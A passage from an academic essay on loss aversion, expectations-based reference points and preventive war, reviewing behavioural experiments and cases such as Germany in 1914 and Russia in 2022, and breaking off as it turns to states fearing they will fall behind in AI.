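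Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017), in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, largely avoided this problem in three of their groups by telling everyone that they might receive $0 or $14 instead of their earnings. Only the probabilities differed between these groups. At least the stricter versions of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory predict that people will work more as the $14 becomes more likely. But average earnings were $7.35 when the probability of receiving $14 was one-eighth, $4.86 when it was two-eighths and $8.34 when it was three-eighths. Each group had only about 30 people, but both the fall and the recovery were statistically significant. A reference point set by the status quo cannot explain this pattern either, because the probabilities should then have made no difference.

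### Swapping mugs for pens

Kőszegi and Rabin attribute the endowment effect, people's quick attachment to things they have just received, to the expectation of keeping them. Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, gave people a mug and told them they would have either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. A coin flipped in front of them decided which chance they had. Of the people with a 10 per cent chance of being allowed to swap, 77 per cent chose to keep the mug if they got the choice, compared with 43 per cent of those with a 90 per cent chance. In a separate experiment, people with a high chance of getting an item valued it 20 to 30 per cent more than people with a low chance.

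The mug experiment had only 45 participants, and its result was fragile. The pattern reversed in an earlier version with 63 people, who did not see that their odds were random. Only 38 per cent of those unlikely to be able to swap chose to keep the mug, against 71 per cent of the others. Some may have assumed that a mug they were unlikely to be able to trade was the worse item.

Heffetz and List (2014), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, ran similar experiments with 560 people and made the random assignment clear. People were no more attached to an item when they were unlikely to be able to trade it, and if anything slightly less. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference as large as the 34 percentage points Ericson and Fuster had found. Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger (2019), in *Randomizing Endowments*, varied the chance that 930 participants would be forced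 to swap, and found only tentative support for the theory.

### Knowing the odds and getting used to them

Heffetz and List had quizzed their participants on the odds, so misunderstanding was an unlikely explanation. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, a belief sets the reference point if people have held it for some time before the outcome. Heffetz wondered whether people can know a probability without having got used to it, and suggested that the belief also has to "sink in".

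To test this, Heffetz gave 480 people in Jerusalem either a water bottle or a chocolate bar, with a one-in-six or five-in-six chance of being allowed to swap. Before choosing, everyone rolled a die 18 times and coloured in a square after each roll. For most participants, the two colours stood for the same one-in-six odds that governed their swap, and for the rest they stood for odd and even numbers. The table combines these results with comparable ones from Heffetz and List, for a total of 822 people. It shows how many percentage points more often people chose an item if a coin flip had assigned it to them.

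| Preparation | Swap likely to be possible | Swap unlikely to be possible |
|---|---|---|
| No die rolls, or rolls with irrelevant odds | 21 | 7 |
| Rolls showing the relevant odds | 2 | 20 |

In the theory, attachment should be at least as strong when a swap is unlikely as when it is likely. This held only for people who had watched demonstrations of the relevant odds. But when Heffetz added similar demonstrations to the counting task, in two experiments with 247 people, he found no significant effect of expectations on effort.

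If people have to get used to a belief before it sets their reference point, the date a forecast of decline reached the cabinet would show when leaders learned of it, but not when they had got used to it. Repeated experience of the decline's effects, such as budget rounds in which they could no longer match the rival, might be a better sign that they had.

The experiments provide little evidence on how long the reference point takes to adjust to a new expectation. Heffetz notes that a few minutes may be enough for a small item about which people had no earlier expectations, but that long-held expectations about something important could take much longer to change. In 2012, David Gill and Victoria Prowse found that adjustment was "essentially instantaneous" in a competition between pairs of workers. The participants in all these experiments were forming an expectation about something new.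 An hour-long experiment cannot reproduce the situation of leaders facing decline, who have to give up an expectation they may have held for their whole careers.

### People who weigh gains more than losses

All the tests so far assumed that everyone is loss-averse. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, dropped this assumption. They first measured how each person weighed gains and losses, and then changed that person's expectations. About three-quarters of participants gave more weight to losses, and about a quarter were gain-seeking, giving more weight to gains. In the theory, the two types should respond in opposite ways to a change in expectations, so an experiment that averages over both could find no effect even if the theory were right.

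This seems to have happened in their exchange experiment, with 1,024 people in Bonn. Some participants could choose whether to swap their item. Others faced a 50 per cent chance of having to swap regardless of their choice, which should make loss-averse people more willing to give the item up, to avoid disappointment. On average the chance of a forced swap made no difference, as 38 per cent of each group chose to swap. But the fitted results imply that it raised the share choosing to swap by about 21 percentage points among people who weighed losses 2.5 times as much as gains, and lowered it by about 23 points among those who weighed losses half as much as gains.

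In the other experiment, 500 people in San Diego transcribed blurry Greek text for a piece rate that they had a 50 per cent chance of receiving. Otherwise they would get either $20 or nothing. They offered about 26 per cent more effort when $20 was more likely than nothing, and the increase was larger for people who were more loss-averse. If expectations set the reference point, gain-seeking participants should have worked less in that case, but on average they worked slightly more.

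This is the best evidence so far that expectations affect the reference point, and it offers a plausible reason why earlier studies disagreed. It also suggests that expectations are not the whole explanation. In the exchange experiment, the effect changed direction at a loss weight of about 1.5, whereas the theory predicts a change at 1. Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that the status quo, attention and other influences may also have affected the results.

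Differences in how much weight leaders give to losses matter for the state at 200, which will fall to 150 if it waits and has an even chance of ending at 200 or 95 if it fights. The table repeats the earlier calculation, including consumption utility, for different weights. A positive figure means the leader prefers war.

| Weight of a loss compared with a gain | Leaders expected to stay at 200 | Leaders already expected 150 |
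|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | +0.3 | −25.1 |
| 1.5 | −0.7 | −12.4 |
| 1 | −1.3 | −3.9 |
| 0.5 | −1.9 | +4.6 |

Leaders who weigh losses half as much as gains wait if the decline surprises them but fight once they have got used to it. When their reference point is 200, they see only losses, which do not trouble them much, so they wait because that gives the better average result. When it is 150, fighting offers a chance to gain 50, which attracts them strongly. In this example, getting used to decline makes most leaders more peaceful, but it could make a gain-seeking minority more dangerous.

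The average participant in these experiments weighed losses about 1.5 to 1.65 times as much as gains. At that weight, even surprised leaders would wait. But this depends on how bad the war is. If defeat left the state at 100 instead of 95, surprised leaders would fight at any of the four weights.

### Choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble

The television game *Deal or No Deal* is closer to a decision about whether to risk a war than working longer or swapping mugs is, because contestants repeatedly choose between a sure sum and a gamble. Each contestant holds a sealed case containing an unknown prize and opens other cases to see which prizes are gone. After each round, a "banker" offers to buy the contestant's case. Opening a case with a large prize sharply lowers what the contestant can expect to win.

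In *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) analysed choices on the game show of that name and in classroom versions of it. Contestants became less cautious after doing much worse than they had expected, and also after doing better. Both changes make sense if people keep judging prizes against their earlier expectations for a while. After very bad luck, every remaining prize looks like a loss, and diminishing sensitivity makes the gamble more attractive. After very good luck, even the worst likely result may look like a gain, so loss aversion no longer discourages the gamble.

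Contestants who lose the chance of a large prize, like leaders who receive a bad forecast, lose a prospect rather than something they owned. Losing the prospect was apparently enough to change how contestants gambled. But a contestant cannot put the large prize back into the game, whereas a government may think that war can restore the future it expected. The show also doesn't separate the effects of expectations from those of aspirations, since a contestant may have hoped for the largest prize without expecting to win it.

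Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, tested Kőszegi and Rabin's prediction that people are more willing to take a risk they already expected. As predicted, people were almost risk-neutral when the gamble stayed fixed and the sure amount changed from one choice to the next, and more cautious when the sure amount stayed fixed and the gamble changed.

In a less favourable 2020 study, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu found little support for expectations as the reference point. They offered people gambles worth up to a week's salary and estimated which reference point best explained each person's choices. The two most common were the status quo and a security level, the highest outcome a person could guarantee by choosing carefully. Participants had only just seen the gambles, so the result counts more against expectations formed on the spot than against those held for years.

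The two common reference points, the status quo and the security level, lead the declining state to opposite decisions. Leaders who measure from the status quo of 200 fight if they count only gains and losses. Leaders wait if they measure from the security level of 150, which is the position that waiting guarantees, even if they have just learned of the decline.

### When the baseline itself feels bad

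Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference-Point Theory*, also argue that people choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble use the sure outcome as their reference point, which for the declining state is again 150. But in their account, people can feel good or bad about the reference point rather than neutral. Those who feel good about it tend to worry more about doing worse, while those who feel bad about it tend to care more about doing better and are more willing to gamble.

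In one experiment, 776 people chose between a job with known conditions and a riskier one. For example, the sure job might be in a place with an average winter temperature of 40°F, while the risky job had an even chance of 20°F or 60°F. Of those who felt good about the sure job, 20 per cent chose the risky one, compared with 44 per cent of those who felt bad about it. In another experiment, 1,200 people considered a bet with an even chance of winning or losing the same sum, between $5 and $500. Of those who felt good about refusing the bet, 20 per cent took it, compared with 64 per cent of those who felt bad about refusing.

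A third experiment, with 630 people, used a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600. The sure option saves 200 people and lets 400 die. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 82 per cent chose the sure option, but when they were described in terms of lives lost, 63 per cent chose the gamble. Most people felt good about saving 200 and bad about 400 deaths. Ministers might likewise react differently to an adviser who says the state will keep three-quarters of its position and one who says it will lose a quarter.

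So leaders may fully accept a forecast of 150 as their baseline and still hate it. Leaders who count only gains and losses from 150 would fight if they gave a loss less than about 0.92 times the weight of an equal gain. This weakens the argument that an expected decline must stop driving leaders towards war once it becomes their baseline.

The evidence for this has limits. All the choices were hypothetical. In the job and betting experiments, people chose before describing their feelings, so some may have reported feelings that justified their choice. More than half of those who felt bad about the sure job still took it. Mellers and Yin's account does not explain why a baseline feels bad. If leaders dislike 150 because they remember 200, the old position still acts as a second reference point.

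### Realized and paper losses

Studies had long disagreed about whether people take more or less risk after losing money. *The Realization Effect* (Imas, 2016) explained the disagreement by distinguishing realized losses, which have been settled, from paper losses, which are visible but still open. People avoided risk after a realized loss, but after a paper loss of the same size they took more risk to try to win the money back.

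A forecast decline is more like a paper loss, because leaders can see it coming and may think they can still prevent it. On this analogy, a state would be most inclined to gamble before its decline is complete, and settling the loss would make it more cautious. The analogy is imperfect because a paper loss has already happened and only remains to be settled, while a forecast decline is still to come.

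Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber repeated Imas's experiment in 2021 and extended it to gains. People again took more risk when earlier results remained unsettled, whether they had won or lost. But the effect appeared only with gambles that offered a small chance of a large gain. *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (Nielsen, 2019) tested gambles with a small chance of a large loss. People took less risk after losing, and settling the loss made little difference.

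Prospect theory offers a possible explanation. Suppose someone has lost 50 and can either stop or take one of two gambles that average zero. One, the long shot, has a one-in-six chance of winning 50 and otherwise loses 10. The other has a five-in-six chance of winning 10 and otherwise loses 50. The person measures outcomes from their position before the loss until the loss is settled, and from their present position after that. The table uses the 1992 value function and the median estimates of probability weighting.

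| Choice | Loss still open | Loss settled |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | −70.4 | 0 |
| Long shot | −57.9 | −4.5 |
| Probable small win | −74.3 | −11.4 |

The person takes the long shot only while the loss is open, because winning would then erase the whole loss and people give small chances too much weight. The probable small win is unattractive whether or not the loss is open, because people also give too much weight to the small chance of losing another 50.

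The kind of war therefore matters. A weak state with a small chance of restoring its position by winning faces something like the long shot, whereas a strong state that will probably win but might suffer a catastrophe faces something closer to Nielsen's gambles, in which an open loss did not make people bolder. Our example uses an even chance, which is also outside the range where Merkle and colleagues found the effect.

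It is also hard to say when a state's loss is settled. A bet is settled when the loser hands over the cash, but a government that has lost a province may refuse to recognize the new border and plan to recover the land. Its leaders may therefore still see the province as a paper loss, which could reconcile Imas's result with Levy's hypothesis that leaders take excessive risks to recover what they have already lost.

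### From participants to governments

None of these experiments asked people about a country in decline, so none separates what a government expects from what it has now. A survey experiment could do so by having everyone read about a country at 200 that will soon fall to 150, with the same rival and the same chances in a war. Half would learn that its government had expected the fall for ten years, and half that it had just found out. If support for force were higher in the second group, the commitment problem could not explain the difference, because the country's prospects would be equally bad in both groups. A survey that only compared a declining country with a stable one could not tell the two explanations apart.

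Such a survey would still measure the views of people who would not have to decide. The existing experiments also mostly involve small stakes. Students in Abeler and colleagues' experiment earned €8.70 on average, plus a fee for showing up. The game show involves far larger sums, and its results suggest that earlier expectations can still matter when a choice is important to the person making it. But a contestant who gambles badly only misses out on a prize, whereas a government may lose much of what its country already has.

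Leaders may also differ from the participants in how they weigh gains and losses. Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite work that found up to 59 per cent of the general population to be gain-seeking, compared with about a quarter of students. Nobody has a comparable figure for heads of government, but people unusually willing to take risks may be more likely to reach high office. Some members of a cabinet may be gain-seeking and others not, so the same forecast could push them in different directions.

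Knowing how a particular leader gambles with money would not be enough either. Campos-Mercade and colleagues measured the same people's attitudes to losses through choices about work and choices about lotteries. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.09, and the lottery measure did not predict how expectations would affect the same person's work. If attitudes to losses differ this much between two tasks in a single session, a leader's caution in business or domestic politics is weak evidence of how they would respond to losing ground to a rival.

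## 2007 to 2026: when declining states fought and when they waited

If leaders treat a forecast decline as a loss, they should want to fight early, while they still have a large advantage. But Krebs and Rapport (2012) point out in *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons* that declining states tend to wait until their advantage is small.

Suppose the state at 200, which will fall to 150 if it never fights, has a 60 per cent chance of keeping its position if it fights today but only 50 per cent if it fights in a few years. For leaders who measure from 200, war is worth −54.1 today and −67.6 later, while accepting the decline is worth −70.4. Leaders willing to fight later should be even more willing to fight now. A theory in which forecast losses drive leaders to war therefore has to explain why they wait.

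### Thinking about a distant decline

Krebs and Rapport base part of their answer on construal level theory, a psychological theory which holds that people tend to think of distant events abstractly and optimistically, and of near ones in concrete detail. For example, someone who agrees to give a lecture next year thinks about why it would be worthwhile, but a week before the lecture they think about preparing slides and catching trains.

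A government considering preventive war compares a near event with a distant one. Ministers can picture a war this summer in detail, including the casualties and the allies who might not join. The decline they would be fighting to prevent is ten years away, so they can easily hope that the rival's growth will slow or that diplomacy will deal with it. As the date approaches, they can see that growth in the rival's new divisions and railway lines. By then the decline seems as real as the war, but the government has lost much of its advantage.

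A forecast of decline could therefore become more vivid while leaders are getting used to it. If they adjust quickly, they will have accepted the decline before it alarms them. But Levy's evidence on losses suggests that they adjust slowly, so they could become alarmed while still comparing their position with the old one.

Leaders may also delay war for reasons other than optimism. Dvir (2021) proposes that people with long time horizons consider a larger and more varied set of options than people with short ones. A leader who looks far ahead may put off war because an alliance or an economic reform still seems possible, without being complacent about the rival.

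### Putting off a costly war

Krebs and Rapport also draw on hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount steeply over the near future and more gently after that. A hardship today seems much worse than the same hardship next year, but a hardship in ten years seems only slightly worse than one in eleven. People who discount this way often plan to do something unpleasant soon and then postpone it when the time comes.

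Suppose leaders have decided that they must fight within four years. The war would cost 10 if they fought this year, then 11, 13 and 17 in the next three years as the rival grew stronger. They count this year's costs in full and costs in any later year at 80 per cent.

| Year | Cost of fighting now | Next year's cost, as it seems now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.8 | Wait |
| 2 | 11 | 10.4 | Wait |
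| 3 | 13 | 13.6 | Fight |

In the first year leaders sincerely intend to fight in the second, but when the second year comes they postpone again. They fight only when the losses from waiting longer, even after discounting, would exceed the losses from fighting now. If they had foreseen this pattern, they would have fought in the first year, because their real choice then was between losses of 10 immediately and losses of 13 two years later, which they discounted to 10.4. The explanation therefore works only if leaders misjudge their own future behaviour.

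Ordinary discounting can produce a war on the same date. Leaders who discounted costs by 20 per cent for every year of delay would also fight in the third year, but they would have planned to do so from the beginning. A historian could tell the two cases apart by checking whether leaders repeatedly scheduled and postponed the war.

The experimental evidence for hyperbolic discounting is also less secure than it once seemed. Early studies that found declining discount rates mostly used one type of design. Researchers using other designs, which in theory should give the same results, have found constant rates, rising rates and other patterns.

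### Certain losses and uncertain ones

In *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, Streich and Levy (2007) noted that political scientists had rarely gone beyond the standard discounting model, and described behaviour that the model fails to explain. Levy later based part of his argument about preventive war on one of these anomalies, that people discount future losses less than future gains. Krebs and Rapport cite contrary findings that people discount uncertain losses more.

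The two claims are compatible if they apply to different kinds of loss. A bill has a known amount and due date, and some people pay it early to stop worrying about it. A loss that might never happen is easier to ignore because people can hope to avoid it. The asymmetry Levy relies on should therefore be strongest when leaders are sure decline is coming and know roughly when. Krebs and Rapport's findings should apply better to a government that thinks its rival may stumble.

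Most declines look uncertain at first and become clearer as they approach. A government could therefore discount the loss heavily in the early years and much less in the later ones, which would also lead to late wars. The leaders Copeland describes, who think their decline is inevitable, should be more willing than others to act early.

Levy's inference is weaker than it looks, even when losses are certain, because he compares future losses with future gains, while leaders in a loss frame choose between a future loss and the risk of a present one. Suppose people discount future gains by 6 per cent a year and future losses by 2 per cent. Leaders whose reference point is 150 see keeping 200 for another ten years as a future gain and count it at 56 per cent of its full value. Leaders whose reference point is 200 see the decline as a future loss and count it at 82 per cent, so they care more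 about the decline, as Levy says.

But they still wait, because accepting the decline, weighted at 82 per cent, is worth about −57.7 rather than −70.4, while a war fought this year with even odds is still worth −67.6. With the decline ten years away, these leaders will fight only if they discount losses by less than about 0.4 per cent a year. If they care only about where the state will stand in ten years, however, they discount the results of war and of waiting equally, and so they fight.

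Weak discounting would be consistent with the bargaining model as well as with a loss frame, because patience makes the commitment problem more severe in that model. To support the psychological account, a historian would need evidence that the same leaders discounted a development less when they saw it as a loss than when they saw it as a gain.

### Late wars without a special psychology

The bargaining model from the second section can also produce a late war, but only if the decline speeds up. With a steady decline, it produces either an early war or none. In the version where the rising state makes the demands, suppose the declining state's chance of winning drops by four percentage points every period. A declining state whose chance starts at 0.80 fights immediately, while one that starts at 0.70 never fights. A stronger declining state already receives most of the pie, so its rival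 has less left to offer as compensation.

Suppose a declining state's chance of winning a war is expected to drop from 0.70 to 0.68, then to 0.65 and then to 0.55. The rising state can compensate its rival for the first two drops but not for the third, so war starts while the chance is still 0.65. Leaders who understood this from the start would still have waited, because each earlier year of peace was worth more to them than war. Whether a late war supports Krebs and Rapport therefore depends partly on whether leaders thought a large drop was imminent.

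Leaders may also wait because they expect the decline to reverse. Levy reports that Britain's governments in the mid-1930s thought the shift in Germany's favour would be temporary, and he regards this belief as the critical reason for appeasement. A government that expects to recover has little reason to fight early, whatever its reference point.

Rising states can also encourage declining states to wait. Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, argues that scholars overrate the danger of power shifts because they treat the rising state as passive. In his model, the rising state can make public promises that would be politically damaging to break, or limit its own gain in strength. Either can prevent an attack by reducing the commitment problem. Spending money only to signal good intentions has no strategic value in the model because it doesn't reduce that problem.

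Fuerst's main example of successful reassurance is West Germany between 1949 and 1955. He argues that West Germany feared preventive action and so reassured France, partly through the European Coal and Steel Community, and that France then accepted limited German rearmament. In the 1930s, by contrast, Germany exploited French unwillingness to fight by remilitarizing the Rhineland and annexing the Sudetenland. France avoided preventive war in both periods, but its restraint in the 1950s followed real concessions, so it would be a mistake to count both cases as evidence that people ignore distant losses.

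### Germany in 1914

Germany is the most important case because its leaders expected to decline, left records of that expectation and made a decision that risked a European war. According to Levy, German military leaders did not doubt that they could beat Russia alone, even well into the future. They worried that a war against Russia and France together might be unwinnable by 1917, when Russia was due to have completed its army reforms and railway modernization.

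Railways mattered so much because Germany planned to defeat France within weeks and then turn east, which would work only if Russia mobilized slowly. Faster Russian trains could ruin the plan even if the German army remained as good as ever. A modest change in mobilization times could therefore greatly reduce Germany's chance of victory, and in the bargaining model a sudden drop like this can produce a late war.

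German officers had been making this forecast for years before July 1914. Russia had been recovering since its defeat by Japan in 1905. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told Emperor Wilhelm II that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better. In the spring of 1914, according to a later account by the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, Moltke warned that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and urged a preventive war. Russia's latest programme to enlarge its army became law that summer, but it only added detail to the trend the officers had been describing.

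This fits poorly with an explanation based on surprise. In the expectations-based model, leaders who had expected the fall to 150 preferred waiting by a wide margin. If Moltke's reference point was the decline he kept predicting, he should have been among the least eager to gamble on war.

Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, argues that German decision-makers consciously risked war to improve their country's deteriorating position. She adds that some officers wanted "war for war's sake". The military argument she describes was that Germany would soon have no real chance of success in a war with its neighbours. Because that argument takes the decline for granted and is about when to fight, it reads more like the reasoning of Fearon's declining state than like a refusal to give up the present position.

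The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, sounded gloomier. According to the diary of his aide Kurt Riezler, he said in early July that the future belonged to Russia, which was growing and weighing on Germany like a nightmare. Historians dispute whether Riezler rewrote these entries later, so the wording is uncertain evidence. If it is accurate, Bethmann Hollweg fully believed the forecast but had not come to see it as normal. That would fit Heffetz's distinction between knowing something and being used to it, as well as Mellers and Yin's finding that people can take an outcome as their baseline and still hate it.

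The documents show that leaders expected decline and had built it into their plans, but had not accepted it emotionally. Their reference point may have been their present position, but this evidence doesn't require that. German officers had also long expected a major war, and may have used that expectation as their reference point. In the expectations-based model, leaders who have prepared themselves for war find it less frightening, and they go to war if the odds are slightly better than in the original example.

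Bethmann Hollweg's change of course is a useful test because his general view of Russia cannot have changed much in a month. According to Bavaria's envoy in Berlin, he said in early June 1914 that the emperor would not fight a preventive war. In early July he supported Austria-Hungary against Serbia despite the risk of war with Russia. In between, a Bosnian Serb had assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. This made Germany's only reliable great-power ally look more vulnerable and created a crisis in which Austria-Hungary would be fully committed and Russia might hesitate to intervene.

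A long-standing fear of decline does not explain why he acted in July and not in June. The danger to Austria-Hungary might count as a new and more immediate loss, closer to the crises that Jervis studied than to the distant decline in Levy's argument. But the crisis also improved Germany's odds, and even a government without a loss frame would respond to better odds.

Germany's military advantage over Russia was much greater in 1905 than in 1914, as Russia had lost its war with Japan and faced a revolution. Germany provoked a crisis with France over Morocco that year but did not go to war. This fits the pattern that Krebs and Rapport describe. It would also make sense if the German government did not yet know how quickly Russia would recover. It is consistent with the bargaining model too, in which a large drop in power in the near future matters more than a large advantage in the present.

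Levy complained in 2011 that most studies of preventive war neglect what the rising state thinks and does. *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target* (2017), which he wrote with the historian William Mulligan, takes up that question for Germany and Russia before the First World War. Russia had good reason to keep the peace until 1917. But it had given way to Germany and Austria-Hungary over Bosnia in 1909, and in July 1914 its ministers feared that another retreat would destroy its standing in the Balkans. A rising state can therefore see itself as losing. Two governments that both saw themselves that way would have had less room for a settlement than either one's strength suggested.

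The commitment problem explains the German side of the case at least as well as a loss frame does. It accounts for the focus on 1917 and the willingness to fight after years of warning. But it does not establish whether Germany's leaders accepted worse odds than neutral leaders would have. To find out, we would need to know how likely they thought victory was, and their estimates differed from person to person and depended on whether Britain would fight.

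### Sudden news and long warning

Other cases also do not show that surprise determines whether a declining state fights or waits. Levy discusses each shift in the table, though not to answer this question.

| State | Expected shift | How it became known | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1904 | Russia's railway to the Pacific, a larger Far Eastern fleet and a fortified Port Arthur | Over several years | War |
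| France and Britain, 1936 | German rearmament | Over several years | No war |
| United States, 1949 | Soviet nuclear weapons | A test earlier than most American forecasts | No war |
| Israel, 1956 | Egypt's purchase of Czech arms | Announced in 1955 | War |

Japan had more than ten years to get used to the Trans-Siberian Railway, which Russia began in 1891, and it attacked when the line was nearly finished. The Soviet nuclear test was a shock that ended the American monopoly, but the United States did not respond with force. These cases show that surprise is neither necessary for a preventive war nor sufficient to cause one. Four cases that are not a random sample cannot settle whether surprise makes such a war more likely.

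The Israeli case looks like the best support for a surprise-based account, but the arms purchase was also a rapid shift in power. Levy says that when the Czech deal became known, Israeli leaders believed a second round of war was inevitable and had failed to obtain arms from France or the United States. Fuerst attributes the decision to attack largely to Egypt's unwillingness, for domestic reasons, to reassure Israel. Israel also waited about a year before attacking and obtained French weapons in that time. The delay gave its leaders time to adjust to the news and improved their odds.

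Leaders may also fear what would follow a victory. Silverstone argues that British and French leaders rejected war in 1936 partly because they expected even a victory to leave behind an unstable and illegitimate political order. A loss frame favours war only when leaders believe that war could avert the loss, and for these leaders war did not offer a good chance of keeping what they had.

### Britain around 1900

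Britain faced a larger and more lasting decline relative to the United States than Germany faced relative to Russia, and it chose to accommodate its rival. In the 1890s, after American pressure, it accepted arbitration of a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. In 1901 it agreed that the United States could build and control a canal across Central America, giving up its 1850 claim to equal rights. It then reduced its naval presence in the western Atlantic. Elsewhere it looked for partners, signing an alliance with Japan in 1902 and settling colonial disputes with France in 1904.

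The American economy had been catching up with Britain's for decades, and observers had long expected a country of that size to overtake Britain. On the expectations-based account, British leaders had time to adjust to the change, so a concession in the Caribbean did not have to feel like a new loss.

The commitment problem predicts the same restraint. The shift in power was slow, and the United States could not easily threaten Britain itself across an ocean. A war would have exposed Canada to invasion and left Britain weaker against its European rivals. Britain could also expect to live tolerably with a stronger United States, whereas German leaders had little confidence in what Russia would do with its new army. Because Britain had so many reasons to keep the peace, we can infer little about its reference point from its choice.

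In 1899 the same British government went to war with the Transvaal, a small Boer republic with large gold deposits, partly because officials feared that its wealth would make it the dominant power in southern Africa. Ministers were therefore willing to fight over an expected loss of position there while conceding one to the United States. They may have cared more about southern Africa, or become less used to decline there. But the simplest difference is that they expected an easy victory over the Transvaal and had no such hope against the United States. This matches Levy's condition that the preventive motive is strongest when victory looks likely and easy.

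### How often great powers retrench

Britain's response was closer to the norm than Germany's. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) compares eighteen cases of acute relative decline since 1870 and examines how often great powers retrench, meaning that they cut their foreign commitments to match their means. According to a Belfer Center brief, the study defines acute decline as a great power dropping a place in the ranking by share of world economic output.

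Between eleven and fifteen of the eighteen retrenched, or 61 to 83 per cent, depending on how one classifies the doubtful cases. The Cato Institute has cited these figures in arguing for a more restrained American foreign policy. MacDonald and Parent also found that the rate of decline explains how far and in what form states retrench. They think earlier explanations exaggerated how much democracy, bureaucracies and interest groups impede retrenchment. Their 2018 book examines sixteen cases and, according to Defense One (2018), again finds that most declining powers retrenched promptly and in proportion to their decline.

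That range means that three to seven powers did not retrench. This is not a count of preventive wars, because a government can keep all its commitments without attacking anyone, or cut them in one region in order to fight in another.

Still, retrenchment would not be the most common response to decline if decline usually put leaders in a loss frame and a loss frame usually led to war. MacDonald and Parent explain why retrenchment is so common by pointing to competition. States that get stuck in expensive conflicts or pretend to be stronger than they are invite more disciplined rivals to exploit them, so declining states have good reason to moderate their ambitions. Leaders can respond to that incentive even if they find retrenchment painful.

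The count is a weaker test of forecast decline than of decline in general, because each case begins when a state has already lost a place in the economic ranking. In Imas's experiments, people became more cautious once a loss was settled, and a government that has visibly lost its place may find it easier to treat the loss as final. Leaders still trying to prevent such a fall might have behaved differently.

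Economic rankings can also miss the shifts that frighten governments most. Levy notes that statistics on armies, economies and populations do not adequately capture changes such as Russia's railway and army reforms. German leaders in 1914 were thinking about mobilization times, while Japanese leaders in 1941 worried about their shortage of resources and American economic strength. A better test would identify when governments first received forecasts of decline, whether or not the decline later happened, and then track what each government did.

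### Russia in 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is harder to classify. Russia was far stronger than Ukraine, and no forecast showed Ukraine overtaking it. But Russian leaders could expect to lose influence over Ukraine, and the ability to get their way there by force as Ukraine's army improved and its ties with the West deepened.

According to the commitment-problem explanation, Russia attacked because nobody could guarantee that Ukraine would stay weak and neutral. Ukraine had adopted a policy of joining no military bloc in 2010, but its parliament abandoned that policy in December 2014 and wrote the goal of NATO membership into the constitution in 2019. Meanwhile, Western countries trained and equipped Ukraine's forces. In December 2021 Russia demanded legally binding guarantees that NATO would not expand further, and the alliance refused to end its policy of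 open membership.

Russia did much to create the trend it feared, since Ukraine dropped its neutrality after Russia seized Crimea. This is consistent with a commitment problem, but it shows that both sides faced one. If Ukraine had accepted neutrality, it would have had to trust Russia not to use the resulting advantage. When Ukrainian negotiators discussed neutrality in the weeks after the invasion, they asked for outside security guarantees in return.

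This reading is weakest on the size of the expected shift. Several NATO members opposed admitting Ukraine soon, and Russia's occupation of Ukrainian territory was also an obstacle to membership. If Russian leaders expected only a slow, limited change and cared only about the average outcome, they should have been able to tolerate it for several more years. But they may have expected something faster, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake the eastern Donbas with newly acquired drones.

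The loss-based reading depends on which reference point Vladimir Putin used, and there is more than one candidate. He called the collapse of the Soviet Union a major geopolitical catastrophe in 2005, and in July 2021 he published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Both suggest that he measured Russia's losses from a distant past. He might instead have measured them from 2013, when Ukraine had a government friendlier to Moscow, or from Russia's position in early 2022. The decline was mainly a forecast only if he measured from early 2022. If he was trying to recover influence that Russia had already lost, the war resembles the attempts to win back a paper loss and is weak evidence of how leaders respond to losses still to come.

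Movsisyan used the earlier conflict in Ukraine to illustrate how fear of loss makes it hard to coerce a state into changing course. Her dissertation appeared in December 2021, so she did not fit her account to Russia's 2022 invasion. But the idea that states resist losses more strongly than they pursue gains would apply to both Ukraine and Russia, so it is not enough by itself to predict which of them would start a larger war.

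Russia had no single piece of bad news to set off a gamble. Its influence in Ukraine had been shrinking since at least 2014, and the developments of 2021 were small compared with the 2014 revolution and the fighting that followed. In the model of gradual news, leaders who adjust to each piece of news before the next arrives never have a strong reason to gamble. The surprise-based account could still apply if Putin had not adjusted and, until some point in 2021, still expected Ukraine to return to Russia's orbit. Evidence of when he gave up that expectation would be more informative than his speeches justifying the war.

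The timing partly fits Krebs and Rapport's pattern. Ukraine's army was much weaker in 2014, when Russia limited itself to Crimea and intervention in the east. By 2022 Ukraine was better prepared, but Russia had also modernized its forces and built up financial reserves against sanctions, so its leaders may have believed their advantage had grown.

They also seem to have expected a quick victory. The invading force was small for a country of Ukraine's size, and it advanced on Kyiv as if the government would soon collapse. A loss frame explains why people accept a gamble with a poor average result, but leaders who think they will almost certainly win don't believe they are taking such a gamble. If the state at 200 thought it had a 90 per cent chance of holding its position in a war, it would expect to end up at 189.5 on average, compared with 150 if it waited, so it would fight whatever its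 attitude to losses. Overconfidence would then explain the decision to invade better than a taste for risk, although a strong wish to avoid a loss may have made optimistic reports easier to believe.

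## 2025 and 2026: states that expect to fall behind in AI

Russia may have attacked Ukraine partly to recover influence it had already lost, but the decline that leaders might fear from artificial intelligence is still almost entirely a forecast. It depends mainly on systems more powerful than any that exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can, and superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all of it. Some strategists think the first state to reach either could dominate the rest, so a state that expected to come second might attack while it still could.

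### Acting before the window closes

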